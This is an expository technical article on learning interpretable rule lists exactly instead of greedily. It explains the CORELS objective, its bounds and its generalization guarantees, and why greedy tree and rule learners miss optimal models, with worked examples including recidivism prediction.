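# Optimal rule lists: learning interpretable classifiers exactly instead of greedily

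## Rule lists and the problem of learning them

A rule list, or decision list, is a classifier in the form of a chain of if-then statements. To classify a case, a person reads down the chain, stops at the first condition that holds and takes the prediction written beside it. The appeal is that anyone can see why a given case received its prediction. Researchers have used rule lists to predict strokes and to suggest medical treatments, as Larus-Stone (2017) notes in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists*. The following one predicts whether a defendant will face a new criminal charge within two years:

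- If the person is 18–20 years old and male, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has 2–3 priors (earlier convictions), predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 priors, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

The list comes from *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018). Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS), learned it from records from Broward County, Florida, collected by the news organisation ProPublica.

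Two hypothetical people show how the list works. A 19-year-old man with five priors meets the first condition, so the prediction for him is yes. He also meets the third condition, but it is never checked because the first match determines the prediction. A 40-year-old woman with one prior meets none of the conditions, so the last line applies and the prediction is no.

Each line of the list is a *rule*, and its condition, such as "more than 3 priors" or the two-part "18–20 and male", is the rule's *antecedent*. The last line, the *default rule*, has no condition and covers everyone to whom no earlier rule applied. The ordered antecedents above the default rule form the *prefix*, and their number is the *length* of the list, K, which is 3 here. A list with K = 0 is also allowed and gives everyone the same prediction.

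A rule *captures* a record if it is the first rule in the list that applies to it. Two antecedents hold for the 19-year-old, but only the first rule captures him. The training records are the past cases used to learn the list. A rule's *support* is the fraction of these records that it captures.

The cases a rule captures, and its accuracy on them, depend on the rules above it. Larus-Stone illustrates this with an invented data set of 20 people who use either a Mac or a PC. The rule "lives outside California: PC" is right for only half of the people it captures when it comes first. When it follows the rule "under 25: Mac", it is always right, because the people it got wrong were all young Mac users, whom the age rule has already captured. With the age rule first, the list classifies 18 of the 20 people correctly.

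Learning a rule list comes down to choosing antecedents and their order. Once these are fixed, each rule makes the fewest training errors by predicting the majority label among the records it captures, and the default rule does so by predicting the majority label among the remaining records.

### Lists, trees and rule sets

A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, where each answer leads to either another question or a leaf, which holds a prediction. A rule list is a decision tree with one long branch. A "yes" to any question leads to a prediction, and only a "no" can lead to another question. A list of length K is thus a tree with K + 1 leaves.

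Any tree can also be converted to a list, as Rivest (1987) showed in *Learning Decision Lists*, the paper that introduced decision lists. Suppose a tree first splits people by sex, then checks whether men are under 21 and whether women have more than 3 priors, and predicts yes if the second condition is true. Each leaf corresponds to the conditions on the path to it, joined by "and", and every person ends up in exactly one leaf. The equivalent list is "if male and under 21, yes; otherwise, if female with more than 3 priors, yes; otherwise, no". Only the leaves that predict yes need a rule, since the default covers the others.

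Converting a tree to a rule list can lengthen the antecedents, up to one condition for each level of the tree. Programs that search for rule lists usually cap the number of conditions per antecedent, so some trees have no equivalent list within the cap. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), a paper on finding all the near-optimal trees for a data set, reports that on three of its data sets, no rule list came within 10% of the score of a greedily built tree, where the score counts errors plus a penalty for size. Those lists were one-branch trees that tested one feature at a time, so antecedents with two conditions might have narrowed the gap.

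An unordered rule set is simpler. All its rules predict the same label, usually yes, and a case gets that label if any of them applies, so their order doesn't matter. The recidivism list is effectively a rule set, because its three rules all predict yes.

Rule order matters when the labels alternate between yes and no. Angelino and colleagues also ran CORELS on New York police stops to predict whether officers who frisk or search a person will find a weapon. One resulting list predicts yes if the reason for the stop was a suspicious object, otherwise yes on transit authority property, otherwise no on housing authority property, otherwise yes in Manhattan, and otherwise no. The housing rule is an exception to the Manhattan rule, so swapping the two would flip the prediction for every stop on housing authority property in Manhattan that did not involve a suspicious object. An unordered set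 of yes-rules could match this list only with a longer condition, "in Manhattan and not on housing authority property".

Rivest described decision lists as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first. He also proved that, with the same limit on conditions per rule, decision lists can express everything that unordered rule sets can, whichever label the sets predict, and some things that rule sets cannot. In *Research Note on Decision Lists*, Kohavi and Benson (1993) gave a counterexample to one step in his proof and proved a stronger theorem that implies his result.

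### Where the candidate rules come from

CORELS chooses antecedents from a finite set prepared before the search begins. Each antecedent must be a yes/no question about a record.

For the recidivism data, Angelino and colleagues started from six attributes: sex, age, number of priors and three counts of juvenile offences. A categorical attribute gives one yes/no feature for each of its values, so sex gives two. A number has to go into bins first. They cut age into five (18–20, 21–22, 23–25, 26–45 and over 45), priors into four (0, 1, 2–3 and more than 3), and each juvenile count into zero and more than zero. That makes 17 values in all. (The list with the 21–23 bin reflects a slightly different cut; in the paper's main experiments the same rule covers ages 21–22.)

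Each of the 17 values can serve as an antecedent alone or in a pair, such as "23–25 years old and 2–3 priors". Excluding contradictory pairs like "male and female" leaves 116 pairs, for a total of 133 antecedents. Angelino and colleagues put the number at about 130. They then dropped every antecedent that applied to fewer than 0.5% or more than 99.5% of the training records, leaving 121 to 123, depending on which part of the data they trained on.

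The filter does not exclude any rule that would improve the result. CORELS adds a penalty for each extra rule, and in these experiments that penalty was at least as large as the penalty for misclassifying 0.5% of the records. A rule that applies to fewer people than that cannot correct enough errors to offset its own penalty. The binning and the limit of two conditions do restrict what the search can find. If risk really drops at age 24, no list in the search can express that, and none can express a pattern that needs three conditions in one rule. People make these choices before the algorithm runs, and the choices vary with the data. For a smaller set of New York stops, the same researchers used no pairs but added negations such as "the reason for the stop was not furtive movements", for a total of 46 antecedents.

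An optimal rule list has the lowest possible sum of training errors and rule penalties among the lists that can be built from the given candidate antecedents. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes CORELS as a method for finding the best ordering of a fixed set of rules. An optimal list is not necessarily better than lists with other antecedents, or the best list for new people, for whom the runner-up on the training data may be better. Optimality also depends on how size is measured. CORELS counts the rules in a list, while a method by Yu and colleagues (2021), cited in the survey, counts the conditions.

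### How many lists there are

With M candidates there are M ways to fill the first place in the list, M − 1 ways to fill the second, and so on. The number of ordered prefixes of length k is therefore

M × (M − 1) × … × (M − k + 1) = M! / (M − k)!

For the recidivism data, with M = 122, this gives 122 prefixes of length one, 14,762 of length two and about 1.8 million of length three. There are about 25 billion prefixes of length five or less, and about 5 × 10²⁰ of length ten or less. Angelino and colleagues measured about 1.3 microseconds per prefix on a laptop. At that speed, it would take nine hours to enumerate every prefix up to length five and 21 million years to enumerate every prefix up to length ten.

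Nine hours of enumeration would be enough to find the best list, which has only three rules. It would not prove that the list is best, because a longer one might still beat it, and checking all the longer lists would take far too long.

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. There are n! ways to order n names, yet a computer can alphabetise a million of them almost at once because it doesn't have to check every order. Hyafil and Rivest (1976), in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, gave a reason to expect that no similarly fast method exists for finding optimal trees. They studied how to tell a set of objects apart with yes/no tests, using as few tests as possible on average. They proved that a fast method for this would also solve a problem already known to be hard, which is to choose triples from a given collection so that together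 they cover every element of a set exactly once.

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. (An *NP-complete* problem is an NP-hard one whose own solutions are quick to check.) Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Rivest pointed out that finding the shortest rule list that fits a given sample without error is also NP-hard.

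This claim concerns the worst case as problems grow. Particular cases may still be solvable, and real data are often far from the worst case. *A general theoretical framework for learning smallest interpretable models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2026) makes part of the reason precise. It studies the smallest model that classifies every example correctly, and proves for trees, rule sets and rule lists that the running time grows explosively only with the size of the model and the largest number of features in which two examples with different labels differ. The number of examples only multiplies the running time. If a short list is enough and the records have few features, thousands of records are no obstacle in principle. The theorem does not apply directly to recidivism, where no list classifies everyone correctly, but it suggests why finding an optimal three-rule list might be feasible.

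### Greedy learning and the question it leaves

The usual response to NP-hardness has been to give up on finding the optimum and learn greedily, taking the locally best step each time and not revising it later. Rivest's own algorithm for decision lists builds the list one rule at a time. It looks for a condition for which all matching training records have the same label, adds that condition and label as the next rule, removes those records and repeats the process with the rest.

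If some list built from the allowed conditions fits the whole sample, the algorithm can always find a valid next rule. That list also fits whatever records remain after any number of steps, so its first rule that applies to any of them is a valid choice. The algorithm therefore finds an error-free list quickly whenever one exists.

But the algorithm guarantees nothing about the length of the list. It also depends on clean data. If two people with identical features have different outcomes, no list can classify both correctly, and the algorithm halts and reports failure. Rivest left learning from noisy examples as an open problem. Predictions about people nearly always involve such noise, so a practical method has to accept some errors and weigh them against the length of the list. With that trade-off, the argument that early choices do no harm no longer applies.

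The methods that came into general use were still greedy. CART, which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, and Quinlan's C4.5 of 1993 grow a tree split by split and then prune it. Cohen's RIPPER of 1995 adds rules one at a time and then makes local repairs. More recent Bayesian methods search more widely by sampling many possible lists. But Angelino and colleagues observe that none of these methods can show whether the model it returns is the best one, or how far it is from the best.

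Papers differ on how much greedy learning loses by not finding the optimum. *Falling Trees* (2026), which proposes a new kind of tree for ranking risks, says that greedy induction gives up closeness to the global optimum. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) reports that greedy results often turn out to be optimal or nearly so when an exact solver makes it possible to check, and concludes that better search will struggle to beat greedy baselines consistently. Its evidence is a 2019 study of decision trees by Hu and colleagues, so it applies to rule lists only by analogy.

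Angelino and colleagues give a different reason for solving the problem exactly. A court or hospital considering an opaque model would benefit from first knowing whether any short list does as well. If a greedy method fails to find such a list, one may still exist, but a proof of optimality settles the question for the given candidates and training data. This raises the question of whether solving the problem exactly gives a better list or mainly shows how good a list can be.

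## The objective: errors plus a penalty for each rule

To compare lists, a program needs a single number for each one. CORELS gives a list d the score

R(d) = (fraction of training records that d misclassifies) + λK

and an optimal list is one with the lowest score. K is the list's length, and λ (lambda) is a constant that the user sets before the search begins. Angelino and colleagues explain λ as an exchange rate. At λ = 0.01, one more rule costs as much as misclassifying 1% of the data. With 6,217 training records, that is about 62 people, so an extra rule that corrects 70 mistakes lowers the score and one that corrects 50 raises it. The default rule is free. Every list has one, so charging for it would add the same λ to every score and leave their order unchanged.

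The labels need no search, since each rule predicts the majority label among the records it captures and gets only the minority wrong. If rule k captures y_k records whose true label is yes and z_k whose true label is no, it makes min(y_k, z_k) mistakes. With n records in total, and k = 0 standing for the default rule,

R = (1/n) × [min(y_0, z_0) + min(y_1, z_1) + … + min(y_K, z_K)] + λK

Each prefix therefore has exactly one score, and the search only has to run over prefixes.

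### An example with 100 records

An invented data set has 100 records with three yes/no features, a, b and c. Each of the four combinations of a and b occurs 25 times. The label is 1 when exactly one of a and b holds, and 0 otherwise. Feature c is a noisy copy of the label that agrees with it in 20 of the 25 records for each combination. The ten candidate antecedents are a, b, c, their negations, and the four conjunctions "a and b", "a and not b", "b and not a" and "neither a nor b".

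With no rules, the list gives every record the same label and is wrong for 50 of them. One rule that uses only a or only b doesn't reduce the error, because the labels are split evenly whether or not the feature holds. The single rule "if a and b, predict 0; otherwise, predict 1" is wrong only for the 25 records where neither holds. The best single rule, "if c, predict 1; otherwise, predict 0", is wrong for 20 records, 5 for each combination of a and b. With two rules, "if a and b, predict 0; otherwise, if neither, predict 0; otherwise, predict 1" makes no errors.

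| Best list of each length | Error | R at λ = 0.10 | R at λ = 0.25 | R at λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| One rule (c) | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.45** | 0.55 |
| Two rules (conjunctions) | 0 | **0.20** | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Adding a second rule lowers the error by 0.20 and raises the penalty by λ, so the two-rule list is best when λ is below 0.20. Adding the first rule lowers the error by 0.30, so the one-rule list is best when λ is between 0.20 and 0.30, and the empty list is best above 0.30. At exactly 0.20, the one-rule and two-rule lists tie, and at exactly 0.30, the empty and one-rule lists tie. The two-rule list already has zero error, so longer lists can't beat it, and error-free ones tie with it only when λ = 0.

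The best two-rule list does not contain the best one-rule list. The optimal list uses feature c at λ = 0.25 but not at λ = 0.10.

### What the penalty implies about an optimal list

Two facts follow from the objective before any search takes place. Both proofs compare the optimal list with another list that is easy to write down, and use the fact that the optimal one cannot score worse.

The first limits length. The empty list predicts the majority label, so its error is at most 1/2, and that is also its score. An optimal list with K rules scores at least λK, from the penalty alone. Hence λK ≤ 1/2, or

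K ≤ 1/(2λ)

At λ = 0.01 an optimal list has at most 50 rules, and at λ = 0.10 at most five. If a good list with score R′ is already known, the limit tightens to K ≤ R′/λ. In the example at λ = 0.10, the two-rule list scores 0.20, so no optimal list can have more than two rules. A three-rule list would have 0.30 in penalties even if it made no mistakes.

Second, every rule in an optimal list must correctly classify at least a fraction λ of all the training records. To prove this, suppose we delete one rule and keep everything else, including the labels. Only the records that rule captured move, each to a later rule or to the default. Every other record was either captured earlier or did not match the deleted rule, so its prediction stays the same. In the worst case, all the records the deleted rule classified correctly are now misclassified. If they make up a fraction α of the data, the error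 rises by at most α while the penalty falls by λ, so the shorter list scores at most R + α − λ. If α were less than λ, the shorter list would score lower than the optimal list, which is impossible.

A rule cannot classify more records correctly than it captures, so its support must also be at least λ. This weaker condition is quicker to check, and it justifies discarding rare antecedents before the search, as Angelino and colleagues did. A similar argument justifies discarding very common ones. If an antecedent applies to more than a fraction 1 − λ of the records, then wherever it appears in a list, less than a fraction λ of the records remain for the later rules and the default. Ending the list there and making that rule's prediction the default adds less than λ to the error and reduces the penalty by at least λ.

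The condition on correct classifications is necessary for a list to be optimal, but not sufficient. At λ = 0.22, both rules of the error-free list in the example pass, because each classifies 25% of the data correctly. Yet that list scores 0.44, which is worse than the 0.42 of the list with c. The test counts the records each rule gets right, but doesn't check whether another list could get most of them right with fewer rules. CORELS uses both facts to cut down its search.

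### Why length should cost anything

One reason to penalize each rule is that people have to read the list. Angelino and colleagues treat roughly ten rules as the upper limit for a list a person can interpret. The other reason is statistical and applies even if nobody reads the list.

The training error is an estimate of the *true error*, the error on new cases from the same population. For a single list chosen before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the probability of the two errors differing by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of records. For 6,217 records, the two errors differ by at most 1.7 percentage points with 95% confidence.

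A learned list does not qualify, because the search picks it for its low training error, and among many lists some will look good by luck. The remedy is to allow for all of them at once. If there are H possible lists, the probability that any of them is off by more than ε is at most H times as large. Setting that total equal to a tolerated failure probability δ gives

ε = √[(ln H + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)]

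In *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, Pellegrina and Vandin (2024) count the possible lists. There are M!/(M − j)! ordered prefixes of length j, and each rule can predict either label, which gives a factor of 2 per rule. The count has to include the labels because the data determine them. The default adds no further factor, because a list whose default predicted the same label as its last rule would be equivalent to a shorter list without that rule. So the number of different lists with at most K rules is at most 2 plus the sum of 2^j × M!/(M − j)! for j from 1 to K.

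For 122 antecedents, 6,217 records and 95% confidence, the results are:

| Maximum length | Number of lists | Largest gap between training and true error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.9 points |
| 3 | 14 million | 4.0 points |
| 10 | about 5 × 10²³ | 6.8 points |

A three-rule list with a training error of 33% would thus have a true error between 29% and 37%. A ten-rule list with the same training error could have a true error as high as 40%. These are worst-case figures that must hold for every one of the 14 million lists, so the typical gap between training and true error should be much smaller.

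The calculation assumes that somebody fixed the antecedents in advance. If an analyst picks the age bins after seeing at which ages people reoffend, the count should also include the lists that other bins would have allowed. The filter that removes rare and common antecedents also uses the training data, but counting all 133 original candidates instead of the remaining 122 widens the gap by less than a tenth of a point.

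The bound supports some penalty on length, though not exactly the one in R. It grows by about 0.7 percentage points per rule over the first three rules and by about 0.4 over the next seven, so a penalty of λ = 0.005, or half a point per rule, is of the same order. But the bound grows more slowly as lists get longer, while λK grows linearly. The linear penalty is a simplification that makes the proofs above very short.

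Pellegrina and Vandin also bound the *VC dimension* of rule lists, which is the largest number of records that a class of models can label in every possible way. For lists of at most three rules from 122 antecedents, their bound is 25. They cite an earlier result that the VC dimension for lists of any length equals the number of candidate rules, here 122.

### Other ways to score a list

Instead of penalizing each rule, one can limit the list to at most k rules and minimize the error. In the 100-record example, caps of 0, 1 and 2 give the same three lists as the penalty, but a cap can sometimes select a list that the penalty never would. Suppose the lowest errors with zero, one and two rules were 0.50, 0.30 and 0. Under the penalty, the one-rule list would beat the empty list only if λ were below 0.20, and the two-rule list only if λ were above 0.30. No λ meets both conditions, so only a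 cap of one rule would select the one-rule list.

If we plot the lowest error for each length, a penalty can select only lists whose points lie on the lower edge of the *convex hull*, the line a string would follow if stretched tight underneath the points. For example, no penalty selects a one-rule list with an error of 0.30 if the edge runs straight from 0.50 at zero rules to 0 at two rules, because the edge passes 0.25 at one rule and the list lies above it.

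A cap has the opposite defect, because it adds no penalty for rules below the limit. With a cap of ten, the program will add a tenth rule to correct a single record, so the theorem about correct classifications no longer holds. Pellegrina and Vandin use both a cap and a penalty. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) avoid choosing either when they compare tree-learning methods. They average the test error over every size up to some maximum and call the result the area under the size-error curve.

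**Counting conditions.** R adds the same penalty for "more than 3 priors" as for "23–25 years old and 2–3 priors". Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT* that two rules with 80 conditions each are much harder to explain than four rules with ten each. They penalize every *literal*, meaning every condition and every predicted label, including the default's. By that count, the empty list in the example has size 1, the list with c has size 3 and the error-free list has size 7. Going from the list with c to the error-free list therefore adds four penalties instead of one. If λ is the penalty per literal, the error-free list is optimal below 0.05 and the list with c is optimal between 0.05 and 0.15. When antecedents have at most two conditions, as in the recidivism experiments, the two measures can't differ very much, because each rule has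 either two or three literals.

Rudin and Ertekin (2018), in *Learning Customized and Optimized Lists of Rules with Mathematical Programming*, allow a penalty for each rule and a separate one for each condition. They also work out when the per-rule penalty is too small to reduce training accuracy. A list cannot have more rules than there are candidates, so if the total penalty for using all of them is less than the error from misclassifying one record, the penalty only breaks ties between equally accurate lists. For 122 candidate antecedents and 6,217 records, this means λ below about 1/760,000.

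**Bayesian posterior.** *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham et al., 2015) scores each list by how probable it is given the data. The method multiplies a prior, which favours lists of about the length the user expects and antecedents with few conditions, by the likelihood, which is the probability that the list assigns to the observed labels. *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (Yang, Rudin and Seltzer, 2017) uses the same approach with a faster search. The logarithm of the product is a sum of one term for fit and one for size, much like R, but the fit term is different because each rule in a Bayesian list has a probability as well as a label.

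Suppose 29 of 100 people reoffend, and an antecedent splits the 100 into a group of 50 with 5 reoffenders and a group of 50 with 24. The majority label is "no" in both groups, so adding the rule leaves the number of mistakes at 29 and raises R by λ. A Bayesian score would improve greatly. If every reoffending rate is equally likely beforehand, the observed labels are nearly 1,900 times more probable with the split than without it.

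**Description length.** Here the best list is the one that allows the shortest message to someone who already has the features. The message contains the list, followed by the exceptions to it. For a group of n records with m exceptions, van der Linden and colleagues give the length of the exceptions as the logarithm of (b + 1) plus the logarithm of the number of ways to choose m records from n, where b is the largest possible number of exceptions. Base-2 logarithms give the length in bits. The exceptions for the 100 people above take 89 bits as one group and 77 as two. Naming one of 122 antecedents takes about 7 bits, so adding the rule shortens the message. CLASSY, published by Proença and van Leeuwen in 2020, selects rule lists on this principle, as *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* notes.

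Van der Linden and colleagues tested the fit terms of these objectives on decision trees. For 109 data sets, they computed exactly optimal trees under each one and measured accuracy on new records. Trees that minimised the number of errors did significantly better than trees that minimised Gini impurity or entropy, the usual measures in greedy learning. On the size-error curve, the plain error count and a smoothed version of it did best, and only the Bayesian score did not significantly beat greedy CART. This is decent evidence for counting errors if the goal is to make few errors, but it comes from trees rather than rule lists, and a user who wanted good probabilities would need a measure other than accuracy.

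### What the error rate leaves out

**Rare outcomes.** Suppose only 2% of cases are positive. The empty list, which predicts negative for every case, has an error of 0.02, so no list can improve on its score by more than 0.02. At λ = 0.01, an optimal list has at most two rules, and a first rule must identify at least half of the positives to offset its penalty, even if it produces no false positives. Above λ = 0.02, the optimal list is empty, however informative the features are.

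**Unequal costs.** R treats a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad. In medicine or criminal justice they seldom are.

One remedy for both problems is to count each missed positive w times. A rule then predicts yes whenever the share of positives among the records it captures exceeds 1/(1 + w), instead of one half. With 2% positives and w = 49, the two classes have equal total weight and the threshold drops to 2%. If w is a whole number, this is the same as including every positive record w times, so the theorems above still hold for the enlarged data set. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS could use such weights, but they did not try them. Rudin and Ertekin instead let the user add a constraint, such as a false-positive rate of at most 20%.

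**Probabilities and the order of risk.** A list chosen for its error rate can still display a probability beside each rule. Rudin and Ertekin do this in an example that predicts whether an emergency room will be full:

- On summer Saturdays it is full in 15 of 20 cases.
- Otherwise, if it was full yesterday, it is full in 30 of 35.
- Otherwise, if there is football on television, it is full in none of 7.
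- Otherwise, if there is ice or snow, it is full in 40 of 43.
- Otherwise, it is full in 4 of 46.

From top to bottom, the risks are 75%, 86%, 0%, 93% and 9%. The riskiest group is fourth, so reading the list from the top does not give the worst days first.

*Falling rule lists*, which Wang and Rudin introduced in 2015, require the probability of a positive outcome to decrease from each rule to the next. Chen and Rudin (2018) search for the best such list using an objective with a weight w for positives and a penalty λ. *Falling Trees* uses their algorithm as its baseline. Angelino and colleagues point out that even their basic support bounds fail for falling lists. The proof above depends on deleting a rule. In a falling list, the deleted rule's high-risk records drop to a later rule and raise its probability, perhaps above that of the rule before it. The shorter list would then break the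 required order, so the optimal list need not have a better objective value than the shorter one.

### Choosing λ

A user who knows how much an extra rule must reduce the error rate to be worthwhile can set λ to that amount. A hospital might decide that one more line on a card must correct at least one case in a hundred, which gives λ = 0.01. Most users have no such figure and usually choose λ by *cross-validation*. They split the training data into, say, five parts, learn a list from four of them for each candidate λ, and measure its error on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served as the test set, then keep the λ with the lowest average error. The Hoeffding bound still holds after this tuning because it covers every list up to a given length at once, including whichever of them the chosen λ selects.

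Van der Linden and colleagues compared five ways of controlling the size of optimal trees: limits on depth, number of splits and smallest leaf size, a penalty like λ, and a smoothing constant. They tried ten settings for each. For the penalty, these were λ = 0 and nine values up to 0.05, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. All five methods gave about the same accuracy on new records, and all were better than no tuning.

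The exact value of λ often matters little, because the optimal list changes only at certain thresholds. In the 100-record example, every λ between 0.20 and 0.30 gives the same list. The order of magnitude does matter, and two common shortcuts set λ too high. One is to make λ at least 1 divided by the number of records, which speeds up the search. Van der Linden and colleagues object that a tree may need several splits to isolate a single record, so this minimum can exclude larger, more accurate trees.

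The other shortcut is to set λ = 1/n to get a tree with at most n leaves. For a limit of ten leaves, this gives λ = 0.1. A perfect ten-leaf tree then scores 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is worse than a single leaf that ignores every feature and scores at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The largest tree that could be optimal has six leaves, which agrees with the earlier limit of 1/(2λ) = 5 rules.

The gap is wider on real data. An optimal list must score at least as well as the empty one, so K is at most the reduction in error divided by λ. If the empty list is wrong for 45% of people and a ten-rule list for 33%, the reduction is 0.12, and the ten-rule list can be optimal only if λ is at most 0.012. The shortcut would set λ to 0.09 for this list, which has 11 leaves.

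## Why greedy learning misses the best model

Greedy programs never search for the minimum of R. How far they end up from it depends on the data and on how they score each step.

### How greedy programs build trees and lists

CART and C4.5 start with all the training records in one group. They try every available yes/no question, score each by how mixed the labels would be in the two groups it creates, and split on the question with the best score. They repeat this on each new group until it has only one label or the tree reaches a size limit, then prune the tree by removing splits that contribute too little.

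*Impurity* measures how mixed the labels in a group are. For a group with shares p₀ and p₁ of the two labels, CART uses the Gini impurity, 1 − p₀² − p₁². This is the chance that two records drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. C4.5 uses entropy, −p₀ log₂ p₀ − p₁ log₂ p₁. Both are zero for a group with a single label and highest for an even mix. A split's score is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their sizes.

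A greedy program for rule lists works like Rivest's algorithm but tolerates errors. At each step it adds the antecedent with the best score, and it stops when no further rule improves the score.

RIPPER is also greedy within each rule. It sets aside about a third of the records and grows a rule on the rest, one condition at a time, always adding the condition that gains the most information, until the rule captures no record with the wrong label. It then drops conditions from the end of the rule if the shorter rule does better on the records it set aside. Once it has a full set of rules, it tries to replace or revise each one in turn. This last stage can repair a single bad rule, but not a list in which several rules would have to change together.

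### What greedy learning does with the 100 records

In the invented data set from the previous section, the label is 1 when exactly one of a and b holds, and c is a noisy copy of the label, correct 80% of the time. Suppose a greedy program builds a rule list from the ten candidates, using R itself as the score, with λ = 0.06.

The best single rule is still the one with c, which lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26. The program therefore starts with "if c, predict 1".

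That rule captures 50 records. Of the 50 that remain, 40 have label 0 and 10 have label 1. Five of these 10 match "a and not b", and the other five match "b and not a". The best second rule therefore corrects five records, which lowers the error by 0.05 but adds a penalty of 0.06, so the program stops with a score of 0.26. The optimal list, which uses the conjunctions "a and b" and "neither a nor b", scores 0.12.

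Lowering the penalty doesn't make the greedy list optimal. At λ = 0.04, the program adds both remaining conjunctions and reaches an error of 0.10 with three rules. The list's score is 0.22, while the optimum is 0.08. Even at λ = 0, the error can't fall below 0.10, because the first rule captures ten records with label 0 and predicts 1 for them, and no later rule can change those predictions.

CART also chooses c first, because splitting on c lowers the Gini impurity from 0.50 to 0.32, while splitting on a or b leaves it at 0.50. Within each of the two groups that c creates, a and b again give no improvement, so a program that requires every split to reduce impurity stops there with 20 errors. If we force it to continue, it splits both groups on a and then on b, and needs eight leaves to classify every record correctly, whereas a tree that never uses c needs four. RIPPER also begins its first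 rule with c, since neither a nor b alone carries any information about the label.

Some greedy methods succeed on these data. If the program may also split on the conjunctions, it still chooses c when it minimizes Gini impurity (0.32, against 0.33 for "a and b"). When it minimizes entropy, it chooses "a and b" (0.69, against 0.72 for c), and the next split on "neither a nor b" completes the optimal list. Rivest's algorithm also starts with a conjunction here, because it accepts only rules without errors. But if c agreed with the label in 21 of every 25 records instead of 20, the program would choose c even when minimizing entropy, although the list with the two conjunctions would still be best.

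### Why greedy trees cannot use the error rate

Even when the goal is to make few errors, CART and C4.5 minimise something else, because a useful split often does not change the number of errors.

Suppose a question splits a group of 80 zeros and 20 ones into one side with 50 zeros and another with 30 zeros and 20 ones. The majority label is 0 on both sides, so predicting the majority makes 20 errors, the same as before the split. But the split has isolated 50 records that need no further splitting, and one more question might separate the other 50 perfectly. The weighted Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.24, so CART treats the split as an improvement.

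Kearns and Mansour (1996), in *On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms*, explain the difference by the shape of the criterion. Let q be the share of ones in a group, let p and r be the shares in the two groups after the split, and let τ be the fraction of records that go to the group with share r. Since the split only redistributes the records, q = (1 − τ)p + τr. For a criterion G, the gain is

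G(q) − [(1 − τ)G(p) + τG(r)]

On a graph of G, the term in square brackets is the height at q of the straight line joining the points on the curve at p and r. If G is *strictly concave*, meaning that the curve lies above every such line, the gain is positive whenever p and r differ. Gini impurity and entropy both have this shape. The error rate is min(q, 1 − q), whose graph is two straight segments meeting at q = 1/2. If p and r lie on the same side of 1/2, the joining line lies on the curve and the gain is zero, as in the group of 100, where q is 0.2, p is 0 and r is 0.4. The error rate falls only when the two new groups have different majority labels. All other splits tie at zero gain, so a greedy program has no basis for choosing among them.

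Concavity does not help with the 100 records, because splitting on a leaves both groups with the same share of ones as before. So p, q and r are equal, and the gain is zero under any criterion of this kind.

Strictly concave criteria such as Gini impurity and entropy might be better in themselves, or they might only suit greedy search. Van der Linden and colleagues found evidence against the first possibility: exactly optimal trees were more accurate when trained by counting errors than with Gini impurity or entropy. They also trained greedy trees on the same data, with the same depth limit of four and tuned sizes, and there the strictly concave criteria gave significantly better accuracy on new records. Gini impurity and entropy therefore improve accuracy by compensating for a weakness of greedy search, and they reduce it when the search is optimal.

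Greedy methods are also awkward for other goals because each new objective needs its own substitute criterion. Van der Linden and colleagues note that researchers have proposed many splitting criteria for unequal error costs, with no clear winner, and that one team that tried several criteria for fairness between groups found no significant improvement from any. An exact solver can minimise the stated objective directly.

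### Why pruning does not repair the tree

CART prunes trees using nearly the same objective as CORELS. It grows a large tree, then finds the pruned version that minimizes error plus a fixed penalty per leaf, for every size of the penalty, and normally chooses among these versions by cross-validation. But it considers only trees it can get by cutting branches off the large one.

In the eight-leaf tree for the 100 records, the two subtrees below the split on c each use three splits to correct ten errors, which reduces the error by 0.033 per split. Pruning removes both subtrees if the penalty per split is higher than this, leaving only the split on c, and keeps all eight leaves if it is lower. At λ = 0.06, the pruned tree scores 0.26 and the four-leaf tree scores 0.18. Pruning cannot produce the four-leaf tree at any penalty, because c stays at the root until every split has been removed.

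### How far from the best a greedy model can be

The oldest result, from Garey and Graham (1974) in *Performance Bounds on the Splitting Algorithm for Binary Testing*, is about the number of yes/no tests used to identify one unknown object among M possibilities. The greedy method always applies the test that divides the remaining probability most evenly.

In their small example, four objects have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the available tests check whether the object is in {1, 2}, in {1, 4}, or is object 4. The greedy method starts with {1, 4}, which divides the probability exactly in half, and then always needs one more test, for an average of 2 tests. The best procedure first tests for object 4. If the result is no, it tests for {1, 2}, and then separates 1 from 2 if necessary. Its average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 tests.

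Garey and Graham proved that the ratio of the greedy tree's average path length to the optimal tree's can become arbitrarily large, even if all objects are equally likely. The theorem does not concern tree size, since every procedure that identifies M objects ends in M leaves. Later papers, including the one by van der Linden and colleagues, nevertheless cite it as proof that greedy trees can be arbitrarily larger than optimal ones. The guaranteed ratio is only about a tenth of log₂ M / log₂ log₂ M, so it does not exceed 1 until M passes 10¹⁷. Garey and Graham noted that their construction was large, and that unequal probabilities give large ratios with far fewer objects. They also cited Shannon's result that the greedy method is always within one test of the optimum when every possible yes/no question is available. The large ratios arise when the set of questions is limited, as it is in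 CART and CORELS.

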